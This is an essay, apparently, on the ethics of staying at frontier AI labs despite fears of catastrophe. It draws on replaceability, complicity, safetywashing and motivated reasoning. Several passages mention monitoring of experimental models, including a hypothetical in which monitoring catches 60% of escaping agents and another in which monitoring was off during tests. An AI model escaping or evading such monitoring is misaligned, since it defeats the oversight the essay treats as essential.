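Most lab employees have said nothing in public, but their silence is only weak evidence that they are content. Suppose a worried employee has a 2% chance of publicly criticising the lab in a given year, and an unworried one never does. About 98% of worried employees would then stay silent that year too, so an observer could learn almost nothing from one person's silence. If ten employees criticised the lab in a year, the observer could estimate that about 500 were worried. If the chance of speaking were 10%, the estimate would be only 100.

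Open letters are better evidence than resignations of how common the concern is, because signing with hundreds of colleagues is much safer than resigning alone. Nolan reports that more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs signed a letter in July 2026 calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. But because signing is safer, it is weaker evidence than resigning that a person feels strongly. People can also sign while thinking that their own employer is behaving well.

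### "It's happening anyway"

The phrase Coxon put in quotation marks is a short version of the replaceability argument, which says that one's work does little harm because someone else would otherwise do it. For a lab researcher it goes roughly like this:

1. If I resign, the lab will hire someone about as good as me.
2. Its next model will therefore arrive at about the same time.
3. I am responsible only for the difference I make.
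4. So I do little or no harm by staying.

The philosopher Bernard Williams described a similar case in 1973. George, a chemist who needs work to support his family, opposes chemical and biological weapons. A colleague offers him a job in a laboratory that develops them, and says that if George refuses, the job will go to a man who would pursue the research with far more zeal. If only consequences matter, George should obviously take the job. Williams thought this reasoning was much too quick, because it treats George's deepest commitments as just one more thing to weigh.

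The first two premises are partly true. If one person leaves a pretraining team of 200 equally productive people, the job stays empty for three months, and the replacement is 95% as productive for the rest of the year, the team loses about 0.29 person-years out of 200. That puts the lab about half a day behind, assuming the team's progress depends only on staff time.

Even half a day's delay at one lab could matter if the stakes are as high as these researchers believe. Suppose that each extra day of preparation lowers the chance of human extinction by 1 in 100,000, and that a delay at one lab holds up the whole field for a tenth as long. Half a day's delay at the lab then lowers the chance by 1 in 2 million, an expected saving of 4,000 lives among the 8 billion people alive. These figures are invented, and the benefit could be zero if rivals took the lead. But anyone who talks about a 10%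 risk of extinction can't dismiss their own contribution just because it is small.

The argument also applies only to one person leaving at a time. If 150 of the 200 left together, the lab couldn't replace them in three months, even though each could truthfully have said that leaving alone would make little difference. Coxon seems to have had this in mind, since he asked researchers to call for different conditions, which they could do together without resigning.

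### Influence from inside

People who stay at a lab despite worrying about safety often argue that it will behave better with them than without them. For this to be true, the lab's decisions have to depend partly on what its staff think, and the worried employees need some influence over those decisions. They also have to stay worried, and be willing to use their influence when doing so requires sacrifice.

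A researcher who claims to be a good influence inside a lab can't easily also say that anyone could do the job, because they would have to explain why a replacement wouldn't have the same influence. One answer is that skill at training models may be easier to replace than concern about them. But then the researcher's case for staying depends on acting differently from the replacement, for example by objecting to a launch.

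OpenAI's record gives reasons to doubt the argument. The company publicly promised Leike's team computing power, yet he said he had to struggle for it. In February 2026 OpenAI dismantled its mission alignment team, whose purpose was to make sure that AGI benefits everyone, according to Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026). Anthropic's record supports the argument better, since a company without many worried people would have found it harder to move so many technical staff to safety work in November.

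James Thomson, who had worked on East Asia policy in the White House and the State Department, described a related problem in 1968, which he called the "effectiveness trap". Officials with doubts about the Vietnam War kept quiet in one meeting so that people would listen to them at a later, more important one. He also noticed that the administration had grown comfortable with its known dissenters. They felt they had done their duty by objecting, and their colleagues felt they had heard the other side. A lab could grow comfortable with its alignment team in the same way.

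Some people accept that they have little influence now but still see value in working at a lab. They can learn what is going on and keep records that may matter later. Capability researchers may take the danger more seriously if they eat lunch every day with someone who worries about it. An employee can also expose serious misconduct that an outsider would never see. And if the company's politics change, it helps to have people there who have already thought about the problem.

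Events in 2026 support some of this. When Coxon resigned, Hubinger and Marks could confirm part of his account because they still worked at Anthropic. paddo thinks this is why Coxon's first post had 169 million views within five days, compared with about 6 million for Leike's resignation. Coxon's leaving and Hubinger's staying each made the other more effective. Coxon was a recent recruit on a pretraining team and could hardly have had as much influence by staying.

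### The fig leaf

On one view, safety researchers can also make a lab look better than it is, because the company can point to them whenever someone asks whether its work is too dangerous to continue.

Critics often compare AI labs to tobacco companies. In January 1954, American cigarette companies promised in full-page newspaper advertisements to pay for research into smoking and health. The body they set up funded many real scientists, some of whom did good work. Meanwhile, the industry used the research to suggest that it was still unclear whether smoking was harmful, and kept selling cigarettes for decades. A scientist could have accepted a grant with good intentions and still helped prolong the sale of a lethal product.

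The comparison fails in one important way, because tobacco companies wanted research that made their product seem less dangerous, while Hubinger tells the public that his employer's product might kill everyone. A company that wanted to hide the danger would not have kept him in his job. But he could still reassure people that someone competent is working on it. The fig-leaf argument needs only that reassurance, so his candour about the danger doesn't fully answer it.

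One critic goes further and thinks technical safety research at the labs does net harm. In this critic's view, labs are scaling up their models too quickly for safety staff to catch up, and many safety jobs are close to ceremonial. The critic also thinks the labs use the research to seem careful, which helps them avoid stricter laws and attract idealistic engineers, some of whom end up making the models more powerful. The critic would rather the labs hired nobody for safety roles and openly admitted that they were racing ahead.

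The claim that safety staff can't keep up is believable, and Hubinger has come close to making it himself. According to Mills, he wrote on X in September that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". But work that falls behind can still be useful. A lab whose monitoring catches 60% of escaping agents is much safer than one whose monitoring catches none, even if both are too dangerous. The net harm claim is right only if the trust that labs gain from the research does more damage than the research prevents. That may be true of a team that produces reassuring papers, but it is much harder to believe of people who find real flaws in a lab's safeguards and get it to stop training until it has fixed them.

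The critic's one exception is that having lab staff there might do some good if they were willing to expose dangerous practices. This is a fair test, and they have partly passed it. Marks and Hubinger spoke under their own names, but they mostly described a shared belief and didn't accuse Anthropic of anything specific. Mills's sources made more pointed complaints but stayed anonymous.

### Reasoning that suits the reasoner

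All the arguments for staying depend on guesses about what would have happened otherwise. *What just happened?*, an essay on the AI safety movement, argues that it is easy to find a story in which one's own research turns out to matter, because the future could go in so many ways. Pay, or just a strong wish to have an impact, can lead a person to favour the convenient stories. The essay says this produced "extremely motivated reasoning about counterfactuals" inside AI companies.

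It is reasonable to suspect that self-interest influences researchers who conclude that staying at a lab is best, since they also keep their salary, shares and colleagues. But their conclusion may still be correct, and critics have incentives too, since someone who has warned for years that the labs are reckless would find it awkward to change their mind.

Lab employees have argued among themselves about what biases their judgement. One who holds Anthropic shares said that their value barely affected his judgement, and that he had never noticed himself thinking about it when he pushed for something commercially costly. He was more worried about bias from his friends and from having a secure, respected job. Another person replied that people often don't notice what influences them, and he agreed. He may still be right that friends matter more than shares, but nobody can establish this by introspection.

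Researchers can take precautions, such as keeping their spending low enough that they could afford to quit, staying close to friends who think the lab is a mistake, and giving away or refusing their shares. The most important precaution is to write down in advance what would make them leave and show it to someone outside the company. One philosopher who joined Anthropic in late 2025 publicly named a few things that would make him leave, including no longer being able to write freely. He also wrote that there was a serious chance Anthropic would play a part in human extinction, and that in a wiser world nobody would let any company build superintelligence with today's knowledge. But he accepted shares for the time being, partly so that he could give money away and partly for his own security.

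He also accepted that someone who joins an organisation should expect, by default, to strengthen what it already does. A person who joins a harmful company to do good therefore bears the burden of proof, and a general hope of being useful doesn't meet it.

### Blaming people who meant well

In the LessWrong argument about Anthropic's research fellowship, one participant suggested a gentler word for safetywashing, to make clear that it usually happens by accident. Another replied that people objected to the word because it held them responsible, not because it implied intent. This second participant thought they were responsible, just as someone who provides a tobacco company with a fig leaf is responsible even after sincerely talking themselves into it.

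The first participant thought blame wouldn't help. They gave the example of bumping into someone's lunch on a crowded train, where you'll respond much better to "you smashed their food" than to being told that somebody is holding you to account. The other participant took this as a refusal to hold anyone morally accountable at all.

They were partly arguing about different things. The first participant may well be right that blame makes researchers defensive, but that is a practical point about how blame affects behaviour. Whether or not it has that effect, the owner of the lunch has a fair complaint and can expect an apology and perhaps a replacement.

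The philosopher Christopher Kutz gives a more careful account of such cases in *Complicity* (2000). His example is the Allied bombing of Dresden in February 1945, in which so many aircraft took part that the city would still have burned if any one crew had stayed behind. If people are responsible only for the difference they make, nobody on those planes was responsible for the firestorm. Kutz finds this unacceptable. He argues that people who intentionally do their share of a group's joint work are accountable for what the group does, even if their own part changed nothing and they didn't want the harm.

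This contradicts the third premise of the replaceability argument. A pretraining researcher intends to help build the lab's next model, whether or not someone else would have done the work. But Kutz doesn't conclude that everyone is equally guilty, because what people can reasonably demand of a participant depends on the participant's role and on who is asking. A victim, for example, may be entitled to demand more than a bystander.

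Kutz's account is also limited here because the firestorm happened, while the catastrophe that lab researchers fear has not. The group's wrong would therefore have to be exposing everyone to the risk. If Amodei is right that a careful lab lowers the total risk, that exposure may not be wrong, and then the researchers have no wrong to be complicit in. Kutz's account can therefore rule out a bad excuse without settling whether the lab should exist.

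When researchers mislead people unintentionally, their responsibility depends partly on what they knew they were taking part in. A researcher who knows the company will present a paper as progress on safety takes part in that claim and should check that it is true. A researcher who learns only afterwards that the communications team exaggerated the result did not take part in the exaggeration, but would if they said nothing the next time. Honest ignorance is a weaker excuse for someone who could easily have asked but chose not to.

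### An engineer, a researcher and a spokesperson

The fig-leaf argument hardly applies to a pretraining engineer who privately puts the risk of extinction at 10%, because nobody cites pretraining engineers as proof that a lab is careful. Influence from inside is a weak defence unless the engineer has an unusual amount of say. If Kutz is right, being replaceable isn't an excuse. The only remaining defence is the belief that the company as a whole makes the world safer. An engineer who holds that belief, and has tested it on people who disagree, can defend staying. One who has lost it is in Coxon's position and should probably stop doing the work, though not necessarily by resigning. A pretraining team could refuse together to start a run until its monitoring worked, and the company would find it very hard to replace them in time.

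An alignment researcher doesn't need to believe that the company does good overall, because the work might still be worth doing at a harmful one, much as a safety inspector can do good at a badly run mine. But the fig-leaf objection is strongest here, because the company can show such a researcher to recruits and regulators. The best defence is to publish results the company would rather not see and to say plainly what remains unsolved. Hubinger does the second well, but his frankness may also make Anthropic more attractive to the people it wants to hire, and he can't do much about that while he works there. The case for being an employee has also become a little weaker, because some outside evaluators can now study unreleased models without owning shares in the company that made them.

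Suppose a journalist asks a policy spokesperson whether the lab's experimental models run under constant monitoring. The spokesperson says yes, because a manager said so last spring, but the monitoring was off for several tests. The spokesperson has unintentionally misled the public. The fact that any replacement would have given the same answer is a poor excuse, because the assurance would still have been false.

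The spokesperson's responsibility depends mostly on whether they tried to check the answer before giving it. Asking the engineers who run the tests would have taken an afternoon. A spokesperson who asked, and got a wrong answer from someone who ought to have known, made an honest mistake and owes the public a correction, but one who avoided asking for fear of an awkward answer deserves much more blame. Spokespeople also have more power over the lab's honesty than their job title suggests, because they can refuse to promise constant monitoring until someone shows them the logs.
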